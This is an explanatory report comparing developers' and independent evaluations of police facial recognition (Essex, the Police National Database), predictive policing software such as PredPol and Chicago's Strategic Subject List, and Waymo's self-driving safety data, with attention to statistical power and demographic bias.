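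Essex Police kept its setting at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. It said its supplier had made changes to reduce the differences between groups and was working on more. If the force now uses a changed version, neither study has tested it.

### Why one test found half the people and the other found 89%

Chance cannot explain a gap of 38 percentage points. Even if each of the 188 actors had walked past only once, random variation would rarely have moved the Cambridge result by more than about seven points. The threshold was 55 for both figures, so it cannot explain the gap either. The length of the watchlist cannot explain it because the laboratory used 180,000 images, far more than any British deployment, and a longer list does not make the right person easier to find.

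The two tests differed in almost everything else. Cambridge tested Essex's whole system, including its cameras, its vans and where officers parked them. The laboratory tested Corsight's algorithm on video from cameras that the Met had set up in London and Cardiff. Cambridge's test was close to an operational evaluation, while the laboratory's was a technology evaluation.

The National Physical Laboratory also used good photographs. It photographed each volunteer indoors on the day of filming, in even light and without glasses. Police rarely have such pictures. Jennings acknowledges that some images on an Essex watchlist may be many years old.

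Conditions on the street clearly affected the results even within the laboratory's own test. On Oxford Street in London, the software found 84% of volunteers on 7 July 2022 and 91% a week later, though both days were bright and sunny. Across all five days the rate ranged from 84% to 93%, varying slightly more than it did between demographic groups. According to the force's list of dates, Essex ran its Cambridge test largely in winter, so worse light may have contributed, though nobody has shown that it did.

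The most likely causes are therefore the cameras, sites and photographs. The laboratory's 89% is better for comparing Corsight with NEC, because both products were tested on the same video, but the Cambridge figure is more useful for deciding whether the system is worth using in Essex. It suggests that if ten wanted people walk past the van, officers should expect alerts for about five of them, rather than the nine suggested by the laboratory figure. The police case for scanning everyone else in the street depends on how many wanted people the system detects there, but Taylor's advice on the threshold drew on the laboratory figure.

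### Whether the software treated groups equally

The Cambridge finding about Black participants concerned correct matches. Matt Bland, a criminologist and one of the study's authors, told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender who passes the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. This doesn't cause innocent people to be stopped, but it gives white offenders a better chance of passing unidentified. One possible cause is that the developer trained the software too heavily on Black faces.

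The laboratory's result was in the same direction, though the laboratory did not call it significant. The software found 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men, the highest and lowest rates among the six combinations of sex and ethnicity. The laboratory calculated a rate for each volunteer, then tested whether the variation across all six groups was larger than chance would produce. The p-value was 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce at least that much variation about 15% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result significant only below 5%.

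A different statistical test on the same numbers gives a different answer. The gap between Black and white men is 7.8 points, about three times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large between two groups about once in 400 times. That calculation overstates the evidence, because it compares the two most extreme groups, chosen after the results were known. Six groups make 15 possible pairs. To correct for this, the probability can be multiplied by 15, which raises it to about 4%, just under the usual 5% limit.

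That still does not prove the software favours finding Black men. More Black volunteers came on 28 July, when the software worked best for everybody, and the laboratory notes that this contributed to the differences between groups. The choice of test also does not fully explain the disagreement with Cambridge, which compared Black participants with everyone else. In the laboratory's data, the gap between those two groups is only about two points, which could easily be chance.

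Another part of the explanation may be that when software finds nearly everyone, its detection rates can't differ much between groups. Suppose similarity scores follow a bell curve, and Black people's scores are on average a quarter of a standard deviation higher than other people's. If street conditions are poor and the software finds 50% of the others, it will find 60% of Black people. If conditions are good and it finds 89% of the others, it will find 93% of Black people. The same bias would produce a ten-point gap in Chelmsford and a four-point gap in the laboratory's video, and the smaller gap is much harder to detect.

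False matches matter more to passers-by, but both studies had very little data on them. At threshold 55 the laboratory recorded seven false alerts. Its rates for each group imply that one Black woman set off five of them, while an Asian man and a Black man set off one each. Seven alerts from three people are too few to show whether the software treats groups equally.

The pattern is clearer at lower thresholds, where there are more errors to count. At threshold 40, with the list of 180,000, the software wrongly flagged Black women in about 10% of their passes and white women in 0.24%. At threshold 50, it wrongly flagged no white volunteers. The laboratory estimated that at 50, with a more realistic list of 18,000, the software would wrongly flag about one in 375 Black women, well over the police guideline of one in 1,000. The laboratory so judged the software "not equitable" at 50 with that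 list, but equitable with a list of 1,800.

The police's public summary of this test, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists 50 among the three thresholds the laboratory considered. It gives results only for the other two, and those results were favourable.

The system misidentified six people in the Cambridge study. Four were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were, and the researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. If misidentifications were unrelated to race, the probability of four or more of the six being Black would be about 4%. For three or more it would be 17%, so whether the result looks suspicious depends on a single alert. Essex Police told the public that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. But the Cambridge result was weak evidence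 of it, and the laboratory had found strong evidence of it at settings Essex does not use.

The laboratory's definition of fairness also makes it easier for software to pass a small test. The laboratory considers software equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups would not matter in practice. A difference that is not statistically significant therefore counts as no difference, and a test with fewer volunteers can miss larger differences. A later section calculates how large a difference this test could have missed.

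Essex's data ethics committee, an outside advisory group, had discussed the Cambridge findings with the force in November 2025, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). It advised the force not to favour one report over the other and to test with the county's population in mind, which was sensible because the laboratory had not filmed anyone in Essex.

### The low false alert counts from live use

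The police can best answer concerns about false alerts with their own operational record. By February 2026, Essex Police had scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments. Jennings lists 350 positive alerts, 120 arrests and four false alerts. About 1% of alerts were therefore wrong, far lower than the Met's rate in 2019. After the restart, Corsight announced that the Essex force had scanned another 353,000 faces and made 57 arrests without a false match.

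This is even better than the laboratory's test would predict. The laboratory estimated one false alert per 57,000 people with a watchlist of 1,800, which would mean about 45 in Essex's first 2.6 million faces. Essex's watchlists may have been shorter, or its system may have counted some people more than once. Essex also has a smaller share of Black and Asian residents than the volunteer group did, and all of the laboratory's false alerts at this setting involved Black or Asian people.

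Other forces report similar figures. South Wales Police told Computer Weekly that it had had no false alerts for several years and that live facial recognition had never led to a wrongful arrest. The Met reported one false alert from almost half a million faces in its Croydon pilot, but Statewatch notes in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that the force had not released the full evaluation.

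These are the forces' own counts, but an alert that sends an officer to the wrong person is hard to overlook, and Essex Police has officers compare the two faces before they approach anyone. False alerts are probably now rare in British street deployments. The counts do not show how many wanted people the cameras miss. In Essex, only the Cambridge test measured that on the street.

### The Police National Database

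Retrospective searches have a worse record. The Police National Database, which every force in the United Kingdom can search, holds about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office added face search in 2013, according to its *Summary* (2025) of the test results, though other accounts date this to 2014. It upgraded the search, which uses a Cognitec algorithm, in 2021. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, mostly with images from security cameras, phones and social media.

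The Home Office and national policing bodies commissioned an outside test of the algorithm in winter 2023. By then police had been using face search for about ten years, and more than three years had passed since the Bridges judgment. The National Physical Laboratory found that, at the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database.

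False match rates differed widely by ethnicity and sex. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) found that, at a lenient setting, searches for people not in the gallery wrongly returned somebody 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The Home Office's summary omits these figures and does not name the groups, describing the result as a higher chance of wrongly including "some demographic groups" in "a limited set of circumstances".

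Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the match threshold to reduce it. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed from internal documents that the chiefs restored the old threshold after forces complained that they were losing leads.

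At 25,000 searches a month, that fall means about 10,000 fewer searches with a lead. A lead here is any face that scored above the threshold, so it may be a stranger's. Detectives had a real reason to object if many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, and the chiefs needed to know how many did to weigh the loss against the bias. Checking a sample of a few hundred past cases could have given them an estimate, but the published evidence doesn't include one.

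Ministers heard about the bias in October 2024, according to an official answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication in October, and the Home Office published it that December. Between the first warning and publication, police ran roughly 350,000 searches with software they knew to be biased.

They had not told the data protection regulator, the ICO, either. Its deputy commissioner said in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, complained that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

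This outside test was competent and found a serious fault in a system in national use. But the Home Office and the police had commissioned it, and they controlled when the public learned the result and what threshold was used in the meantime.

The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm, which the laboratory had also tested and which could run at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned to start operational tests in early 2026. In its inspection that year, the police inspectorate reported that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so the old algorithm was probably still in use at the time.

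### How well human review works

The Home Office and the police have also always relied on human review. A trained operator examines the photographs the database returns, an investigator checks any match the operator confirms, and officers must find other evidence before they act. After the test results, the police reissued their guidance and training on these steps. The Home Office says the procedure protects the public from the algorithm's bias.

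It did not protect one man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report that retrospective software had wrongly matched him with another person of South Asian heritage. One case does not show how often this happens. In response to the laboratory's findings, the government had asked the inspectorate to examine whether the algorithm's bias had affected people.

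The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, the inspectorate found that police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectors also found that some investigators mistook matches for evidence, and that some did not make enough further enquiries before acting. According to Bot Mutiny, officers in a small number of cases relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

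Staff had also searched with blurred images and images that showed several faces. The laboratory's volunteers had posed for clear photographs and walked past well-placed cameras, so its tests provide little evidence of how the software handles such images. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer have been in the database could be mistaken for someone else.

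Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police were committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". The inspectors accept that it is useful but want a clearer law and stronger national standards. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' report, the government promised an independent watchdog.

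Human reviewers can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but they also make their own, and nobody has published their error rate for the database. Testers could measure it fairly simply by giving trained operators searches to which the testers know the right answers, including many where the person is not in the database, and counting how often the operators pick somebody anyway. CaraComp reports that police do not always log their searches, so for some past cases it may be impossible to find out whether a false match made someone a suspect.

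## Do independent studies of predictive policing confirm its developers' results?

Outside studies support the developers' finding that predictive policing software can identify places where police will record more crime than average. Nobody still knows whether patrolling those places cuts crime by more than using ordinary police maps would. The developers' own trial did not show that it does, and the outside trials were too small to settle the question. Forecasts are also harder to check than facial recognition matches, because nobody has a complete list of the crimes committed in a street.

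### How the software ranks places

PredPol, an American company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold the best-known product. Its algorithm came from a model of earthquakes, in which each shock makes further shocks more likely for a while. Burglars and car thieves often strike again soon in the same place, so similar mathematics can describe crime. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), divide the map into squares 150 metres wide and calculate a crime rate for each one at time *t*:

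rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the square's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of recorded crime. The sum adds a term for each earlier crime in the square, where *tᵢ* is the time of that crime. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω determines how quickly that extra risk fades.

Crime records don't show which crimes were aftershocks, so the software has to estimate this. It starts with a guess at the three quantities and uses it to calculate the probability that the earlier crime in each pair set off the later one. It then uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

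In an example with invented numbers, θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.2 per day. One square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day and no recent crime. Another has a background rate of 0.005, but a burglary there yesterday raises its rate to about 0.021, so it ranks just above the first today. A week after the burglary, its rate has fallen to about 0.010 and it ranks well below the first. The software ranks every square this way and maps the top 20 for the next shift, and officers visit them when they have time.

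### The developers' trial in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm against police crime analysts between 2011 and 2013, in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two of Kent Police in England. Each day the algorithm and an analyst separately chose the same number of map squares. In Los Angeles, officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random, for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. In Kent, officers received neither map, so patrols could not affect the result.

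This was a good test of accuracy. In Kent, 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone and 6.8% in Sevenoaks fell in the algorithm's squares, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% in the analyst's. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, on days when officers were not following the map being scored, the figures were 4.7% for the algorithm and 2.1% for the analyst. The algorithm's squares contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst's. The Maidstone difference (60 crimes against 42) is of borderline statistical significance on its own, but the algorithm did better in every division, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

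The analysts, though, were fairly easy to beat. Mohler and colleagues checked three of them, and none did significantly better than a simple count of the previous seven days' crimes. Depending on the division, 8% to 19% of the squares analysts chose had no crime at any point in the trial. The Southwest analyst followed recent incidents, so only 27% of one day's squares were on the analyst's next map. The algorithm kept 97% of its squares from one day to the next, and 62% after a month.

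Much of the algorithm's advantage may therefore have come from using a full year of crime data, and little from modelling aftershocks. A spreadsheet that counts last year's crimes in each square uses the same data and costs almost nothing. Mohler and colleagues did not include such a count in the trial, although they cite earlier tests on historical data in which statistical models beat long-term hot-spot maps.

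The evidence for their second result, a 7.4% fall in crime, is much weaker. They got this figure by fitting a line relating the number of crimes in a division each day to the minutes officers spent in the marked squares, not by comparing algorithm days with analyst days. On algorithm days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4%, compared with no patrols in the squares. On analyst days, the slope was about half as steep and not statistically significant.

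The random draw determined which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the squares. They patrolled the squares in their spare time, which was shorter on busy days. Patrol time would therefore tend to be lower when crime was higher, even if the patrols prevented nothing.

The difference between the two slopes is also unreliable, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 44% of the time. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom co-wrote the original study, concede that the data are not precise enough to conclude that the algorithm cut crime by more than the analysts did. Yet in the introduction they cite the trial as evidence that algorithms "double the amount of crime prevented".

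The crime totals in the 2015 paper allow a simpler comparison between days randomly assigned to the algorithm and days assigned to the analyst. Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 on 117 algorithm days and 986 on 117 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Across the three divisions, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days, with a margin of error of at least six percentage points either way. The trial is equally compatible with a modest benefit from the algorithm and no benefit.

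George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham had co-founded PredPol, and three of the other authors sat on its board of advisers. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial. The paper discloses the company ties in its acknowledgements. Developers' trials tend to report larger effects throughout criminology, but the problem here is visible in the analysis, whatever anybody's motives. The authors also projected savings of $17.3 million a year for Los Angeles, again compared with no patrols in the squares.

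### The trials in Shreveport and Philadelphia

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, evaluated a trial that police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran in 2012 with federal money. The police had built their own model, which used past crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the season to estimate the probability of at least one property crime in each 400-foot square in the next month. Three districts received maps of the high-risk squares, and three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, so the trial came close to isolating the effect of the forecasts.

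RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell further in the districts with forecasts. But the police had not carried out the plan as designed. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours officers put in fell by more than 60% over the trial. One command gave its officers a dedicated supervisor and had them question neighbours after each crime in a marked square, while the other sent officers who were also answering ordinary calls.

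In the first four months, property crime in the two districts under the more active command fell 35% relative to their comparison districts, a statistically significant difference. Supporters of predictive policing can reasonably cite that figure, but it covers only one command and part of the period, and the advantage disappeared once the effort declined. RAND could not tell whether the forecasts, the tactics or the extra hours had caused the drop. Its evaluators also noticed that the forecasts hardly changed from month to month, much as PredPol's squares had stayed in the same places in Los Angeles.

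In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) asked what police should do with a crime forecast. The team, led from Temple University, used HunchLab, a rival product that combines past crime with information such as household income, building density, bus stops and the day of the week. They declared no financial interest in the software, but they were less independent of the police, since one co-author was the deputy commissioner responsible for patrols.

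The researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard at roll-call which three squares the software had picked. In the second, a marked police car also patrolled those squares and did little else. The third used an unmarked car instead. The fourth had no access to the software and carried on as usual. The property crime phase ran from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. each day for three months in the summer of 2015, and a violent crime phase followed that winter.

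Districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in and around the forecast squares than the control districts, but plausible values ranged from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. Ratcliffe and colleagues report a p-value of 0.21 and call it two-tailed, but their estimate and its spread imply a two-tailed value nearer 0.4. Neither telling officers about the squares nor using unmarked cars made a clear difference. Some officers suspected that local people had learned to recognise the unmarked cars. In the violent crime phase, all three groups that used the software had higher counts than the control group, but chance could also explain these differences.

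The control districts had neither the software nor a dedicated car, so even a precise result would not have shown what the software contributed. A marked car that spends its whole shift around three blocks might well deter thieves, however the blocks were chosen. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge this and say that judging the software was not their main aim. They had also put the software at a disadvantage by making it pick three squares in every district, regardless of how much crime there was, and by adding some random variation because officers elsewhere had found it boring to visit the same places.

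| Trial | Forecasts from | Compared with | Patrols | Property crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohler and colleagues, Los Angeles | PredPol's algorithm | Analysts' maps | Officers' spare time, about 31 minutes per square per day | About 1% lower than on analyst days, well within chance |
| RAND, Shreveport | Model built by the police | Maps of recent crime | Overtime teams, with uneven effort | No significant difference |
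| Ratcliffe and colleagues, Philadelphia | HunchLab | Normal policing without forecasts | One dedicated marked car for three squares, eight hours a day | 31% lower, not significant |

Nobody outside the company reran the Los Angeles trial with the same software, comparison and amount of patrol, so the table does not show two outside teams failing to repeat one success. RAND's trial is the most similar, and its result agrees with the Los Angeles totals when the patrol-minutes calculation is left out.

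### Why the trials could not detect much

Predictive policing is difficult to test because the software's selling point is that it narrows a city down to a few blocks for a few hours, where there is hardly any crime to prevent. In *Was the pope to blame?* (2020), Taylor and Ratcliffe determined how this affected the Philadelphia trial, which they had both worked on.

A property crime happened in one of the three squares on 3.3% of days in the control districts and 1.3% of days in the districts with marked cars. With five districts in each group and 90 days, that is about 15 days with a crime in the control group and about six in the marked-car group. Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated that even if marked cars really did cut the figure by 60%, a very large effect, a trial of this design would have had only about a 14% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

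The researchers then estimated how likely other designs would have been to detect an effect. Running the property phase for 180 days would have left the chance at about 14%, since more days in the same ten districts add little when the districts differ from one another. Using marked cars in 15 districts would have raised it to 24%. A city with 23 districts in each group, which they compare to London, would have reached only 32%. Of the single changes they tried, only making the forecast areas 15 times larger raised the chance above the usual target of 80%, to 85%.

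That last figure is optimistic because it assumes that patrols would cut crime by the same proportion across 15 times the area, which would take far more than one car. As Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge, it would also put many more residents under extra police attention. They also overstate the original result when they call the marked cars demonstrably effective. In a trial this small, much of an estimated effect that reaches 60% may be due to luck, and the true effect could be much smaller and even harder to detect.

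The Shreveport trial had the same problem. According to Taylor and Ratcliffe, the RAND evaluators calculated that crime would have had to fall by 30% for the trial to detect an effect. A police chief would be very pleased with a 10% fall, but none of these trials could reliably have detected one.

### Chicago's list of people

Some software ranks people instead of places. In 2013 Chicago police began using the Strategic Subject List, which researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had developed to reduce gun violence. The first version used arrest records to estimate who was likely to be murdered. It counted the homicide victims who had been arrested with a person, and those who had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees. More recent shared arrests counted for more. Police staff then reviewed the scores and put 426 people on the list.

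Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), the same three RAND researchers who had evaluated Shreveport, studied the results in *Predictions put into practice*. Because the police refused to choose names at random, the researchers compared people on the list with high-scoring people who were not on it, weighting the unlisted group to resemble the listed one in age, arrest history and other respects. This is weaker than a randomized trial because the groups may still have differed in ways that police records do not show.

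Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, but it did bring more attention from the police. Listed people were also about 2.9 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, although only nine of them were. Chicago police said this was because officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting, so people the model had identified as likely victims came under suspicion as shooters.

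The list also missed nearly everybody it was meant to protect. Chicago had 405 homicides in the following year, and three of the victims were on the list. Those three made up 0.7% of the 426 people listed, which is 233 times the homicide rate among residents with no criminal record. A developer could truthfully advertise that comparison, but the other 423 people were not killed that year, and the police had no way to tell in advance who on the list would be.

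The study provides little evidence on whether a good prevention programme could have used these names, because there was hardly a programme to test. Commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the list. Nobody mentioned it in more than two-thirds of the district presentations that the researchers watched at police performance meetings.

The developers kept improving the model and later reported that 29% of the top 400 people listed by a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Of the people listed by the first version, 6.8% were shot or arrested for a shooting within 12 months. The newer model may well have been better, but the developers' figure covers a longer period and perhaps a broader set of events. Saunders and colleagues repeated the figure without testing it.

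### The hit rate in Plainfield

In 2021 The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, and the news site Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts that they had found on an unsecured server. The forecasts were made for 38 law enforcement agencies, but only one, in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough records of where its officers had gone to test them properly. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year's subscription, but its officials said that they had hardly ever used the software to direct patrols. This meant that patrols had barely affected whether the forecasts came true.

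The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts matched a later reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent. This figure is the share of forecasts that came true, while in the developers' trial Mohler and colleagues gave the share of crimes that fell inside a forecast square, so the two can't be compared directly. However, The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) includes the second measure, and the developers' results can be converted into the first because the number of squares per day is known.

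| Place | Share of crimes inside a forecast square | Share of forecasts followed by a crime |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | At most 2.6% |
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | At most 1.0% |
| Plainfield, New Jersey | 10% (34 of 336) | Less than 0.5% |

The developers' own successful trial scored between 1% and 3% on the journalists' measure. Plainfield's forecasts did as well as Maidstone's on the developers' measure, though the forecast squares covered a far larger share of the town. Plainfield could never have scored high on the journalists' measure, because PredPol issued 80 forecasts a day there and only 336 crimes of the relevant types were reported in almost ten months. Even if each of those crimes had matched exactly one forecast, the success rate would have been only 1.4%.

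The Markup's judgment that the software was slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map seems too harsh for some crimes, based on its own numbers. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the same number of boxes placed at random would have correctly predicted roughly 2% of robberies and serious assaults. The software correctly predicted 20 out of 139, or 14%. For burglary, random boxes would have correctly predicted about 3%, and the software correctly predicted 8 out of 116, or 7%.

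Doing better than randomly chosen locations is easy in a town where crime clusters, and, as The Markup points out, any officer would know the worst blocks. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed their own predictions were similar to the software's. The low hit rate also matters to people who live in the areas the software flags. If police had followed the robbery and assault forecasts, about 994 of every 1,000 visits would have been to places where nobody reported such a crime during the shift.

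PredPol's website published praise from a Plainfield police sergeant, who described a robbery ten feet from a forecast location. A captain in the same department told The Markup he did not know how the sergeant had reached that conclusion. The company, by then called Geolitica, did not answer The Markup's questions about the 2023 findings and was already preparing to close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, said it had not bought the forecasting code.

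### Whether the forecasts were fair

Brantingham and colleagues compared the people arrested on algorithm days and analyst days in the Los Angeles trial, and found no significant difference in the shares who were Black, Latino or white. Total arrests in each division did not rise on algorithm days, but arrests inside the forecast squares roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to there being more crime in the algorithm's squares, because arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

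The experiment is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not greatly change who was arrested. But Brantingham and colleagues also concluded that predictive policing "did not result in biased arrests". The trial cannot support that conclusion, because it only compared arrests made under one kind of map with arrests made under the other. The two sets of arrests would still look alike if both maps sent officers to the same sort of neighbourhood, or if officers treated Black and white residents differently whichever map they carried. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of limitations. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in an arrest, which are a large part of what residents object to.

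The journalists compared the forecasts with the population and found that in 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median or not at all (The Markup, 2021). The same was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven. Some neighbourhoods went years without a forecast, while a few had more than 11,000. In Elgin, one public housing complex and the area around it received 2,900 forecasts in 29 months.

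Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, called the data incomplete and erroneous but did not dispute that the forecasts were genuine. The errors he described included forecasts made after agencies' contracts had ended, but the journalists had already removed those. MacDonald said that the software reflected reported crime and directed police to the neighbourhoods whose residents were most at risk. The company had long argued that its software could not discriminate because it used no information about race.

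MacDonald's point about risk was reasonable, because if burglars mostly rob poor neighbourhoods, an accurate forecast will send police there, and some residents will want them. Surya Mattu, one of the journalists, accepted in an interview with Numlock News that crime is not spread evenly and that the analysis measured disparity against each jurisdiction as a whole. The Markup therefore showed which neighbourhoods would bear the burden of extra patrols, but not that this burden was out of proportion to crime. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the algorithm could have concentrated on Black and Latino neighbourhoods and still have been no worse than the analysts.

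In a 2018 paper for an engineering conference, PredPol's founders calculated that the algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino residents of Indianapolis up to 400% more than white residents. They devised a version that spread the forecasts more evenly but was somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change, which he said would have reduced protection for vulnerable neighbourhoods. Police were unlikely to come across the paper themselves, and MacDonald said the company had not given it to its police customers because it was academic work done independently of PredPol.

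### Why recorded crime is a poor answer key

The developers' and the journalists' accuracy figures all compare forecasts with crimes that the police recorded. Where patrols affect what gets recorded, sending officers to the predicted areas can increase recorded crime there and make the forecasts look more accurate.

In a hypothetical example, two streets each have 100 drug offences a month. Police record 15% of offences on a street they patrol and 5% on one they don't. They happen to start on the first street, so they record 15 offences there and 5 on the second. Software trained on these records ranks the first street higher, officers go back to it, and the next month's figures are the same. A tester who checks the forecast finds that 15 of the 20 recorded offences, or 75%, were on the street the software ranked higher, although only half of all offences happened there. If the police had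 started on the second street, the software would have ranked that one higher and scored the same 75%.

In 2016 the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a version of this experiment with real records. According to The Markup, they fed drug crime data from Oakland, California, into PredPol's published algorithm and found that it would have sent patrols disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues accept that such a loop is possible with drug arrests, but reply that the Los Angeles trial used data on burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Because victims mostly report these crimes themselves, they argue, any loop would favour places where residents call for help.

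That is a sound reason to prefer those crimes, and it makes the Los Angeles and Kent accuracy results more trustworthy than a test on drug arrests would be, but it does not fully solve the problem. Victims reported less than a third of property crimes in the United States in 2020, according to federal survey figures cited by The Markup, and white victims of violence are less likely to report to the police than Black or Latino victims. The Markup also found four agencies using PredPol to forecast drug crimes. MacDonald said the company advised against this but left the decision to the agencies.

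Patrols can also make an accurate forecast look wrong, because a burglar who sees officers on the predicted street may leave without committing a crime. In Southwest division, the algorithm's accuracy was 3.9% when officers followed its map and 4.7% when they did not. Mohler and colleagues took this as a sign of deterrence, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

A test in which nobody acts on the forecasts, as in Kent, removes both effects while it lasts, but the year of records that the software learned from still reflects where the police went before. To find out how inaccurate those records are, a tester needs a source that does not depend on the police, such as a survey asking residents about crimes they never reported. None of the trials described here used such a source.

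### What police forces did next

The Los Angeles police department's inspector general reviewed its data-driven programmes in March 2019 and could not determine from the available records whether PredPol had reduced crime. The department ended its own list of "chronic offenders" the following month. It dropped PredPol in April 2020, more than eight years after the first trial began, citing the cost during the pandemic. Chicago police stopped using their risk scores in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable and warned that arrests could count against people even if they had never led to a conviction.

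Kent Police let its PredPol contract end in 2018, after five years. The force said the software had a good record of predicting where crimes were likely to happen, but that it was harder to show that the information had helped to reduce crime, which is close to what the trials found.

Another British project, the National Data Analytics Solution, built a model to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The Home Office funded the project and West Midlands Police led it. Early results suggested the model was up to 75% accurate, but in 2020, before officers had used its predictions, the developers found a coding error. After they corrected it, the accuracy fell below 20%. They reported this to the force's outside ethics committee, which advised against continuing with the model in that form.

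Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of the country's police forces had used some kind of predictive system. It documented where the systems were in use and argued that they were discriminatory, but it did not measure their accuracy or their effect on crime. That August, the government announced an initial £4 million for a map to forecast where crime was likely to happen in England and Wales, and it aimed to have the map in operation by 2030.

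## How reliable are self-driving developers' own safety figures?

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, reports that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. Outside researchers have largely confirmed this, although they rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. They cannot check its competitors in the same way because those companies do not publish enough mileage data. A fleet with good average figures can also still have a specific dangerous fault. Two other developers, Uber and Cruise, lost their driverless programmes after crashes that exposed failures in their testing or reporting.

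### How a developer tests a driving system

Developers test self-driving vehicles in simulation and on closed tracks, then on public roads, first with a trained operator who can take over and later without one. In simulation, engineers can change a recorded journey, for instance by making a pedestrian step out a second earlier.

When human operators take over from the software, they prevent crashes that would show how well it drives. Waymo therefore simulated what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts both real and simulated collisions over 6.1 million supervised miles. The only collision in which the Waymo car rear-ended another vehicle was simulated, and it happened after the other driver cut in and immediately braked. The accuracy of the count depends on how well the simulation predicts other road users' reactions.

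The company also reconstructs fatal crashes and runs collision avoidance tests that compare its software with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard. It combines the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo says it uses the safety case and its wider safety framework to decide whether a version is ready for release, and later checks that decision against the crash statistics it publishes. Outsiders can therefore examine the statistics much more easily than the evidence behind the release decision.

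Regulators have no standard test to use in place of developers' own figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) reports that developers, universities and research institutes have not agreed on a method for assessing self-driving vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, is still researching how to assess them. Its work includes simulation, track tests that mix real and virtual objects, and an independent trip recorder (NHTSA, 2026).

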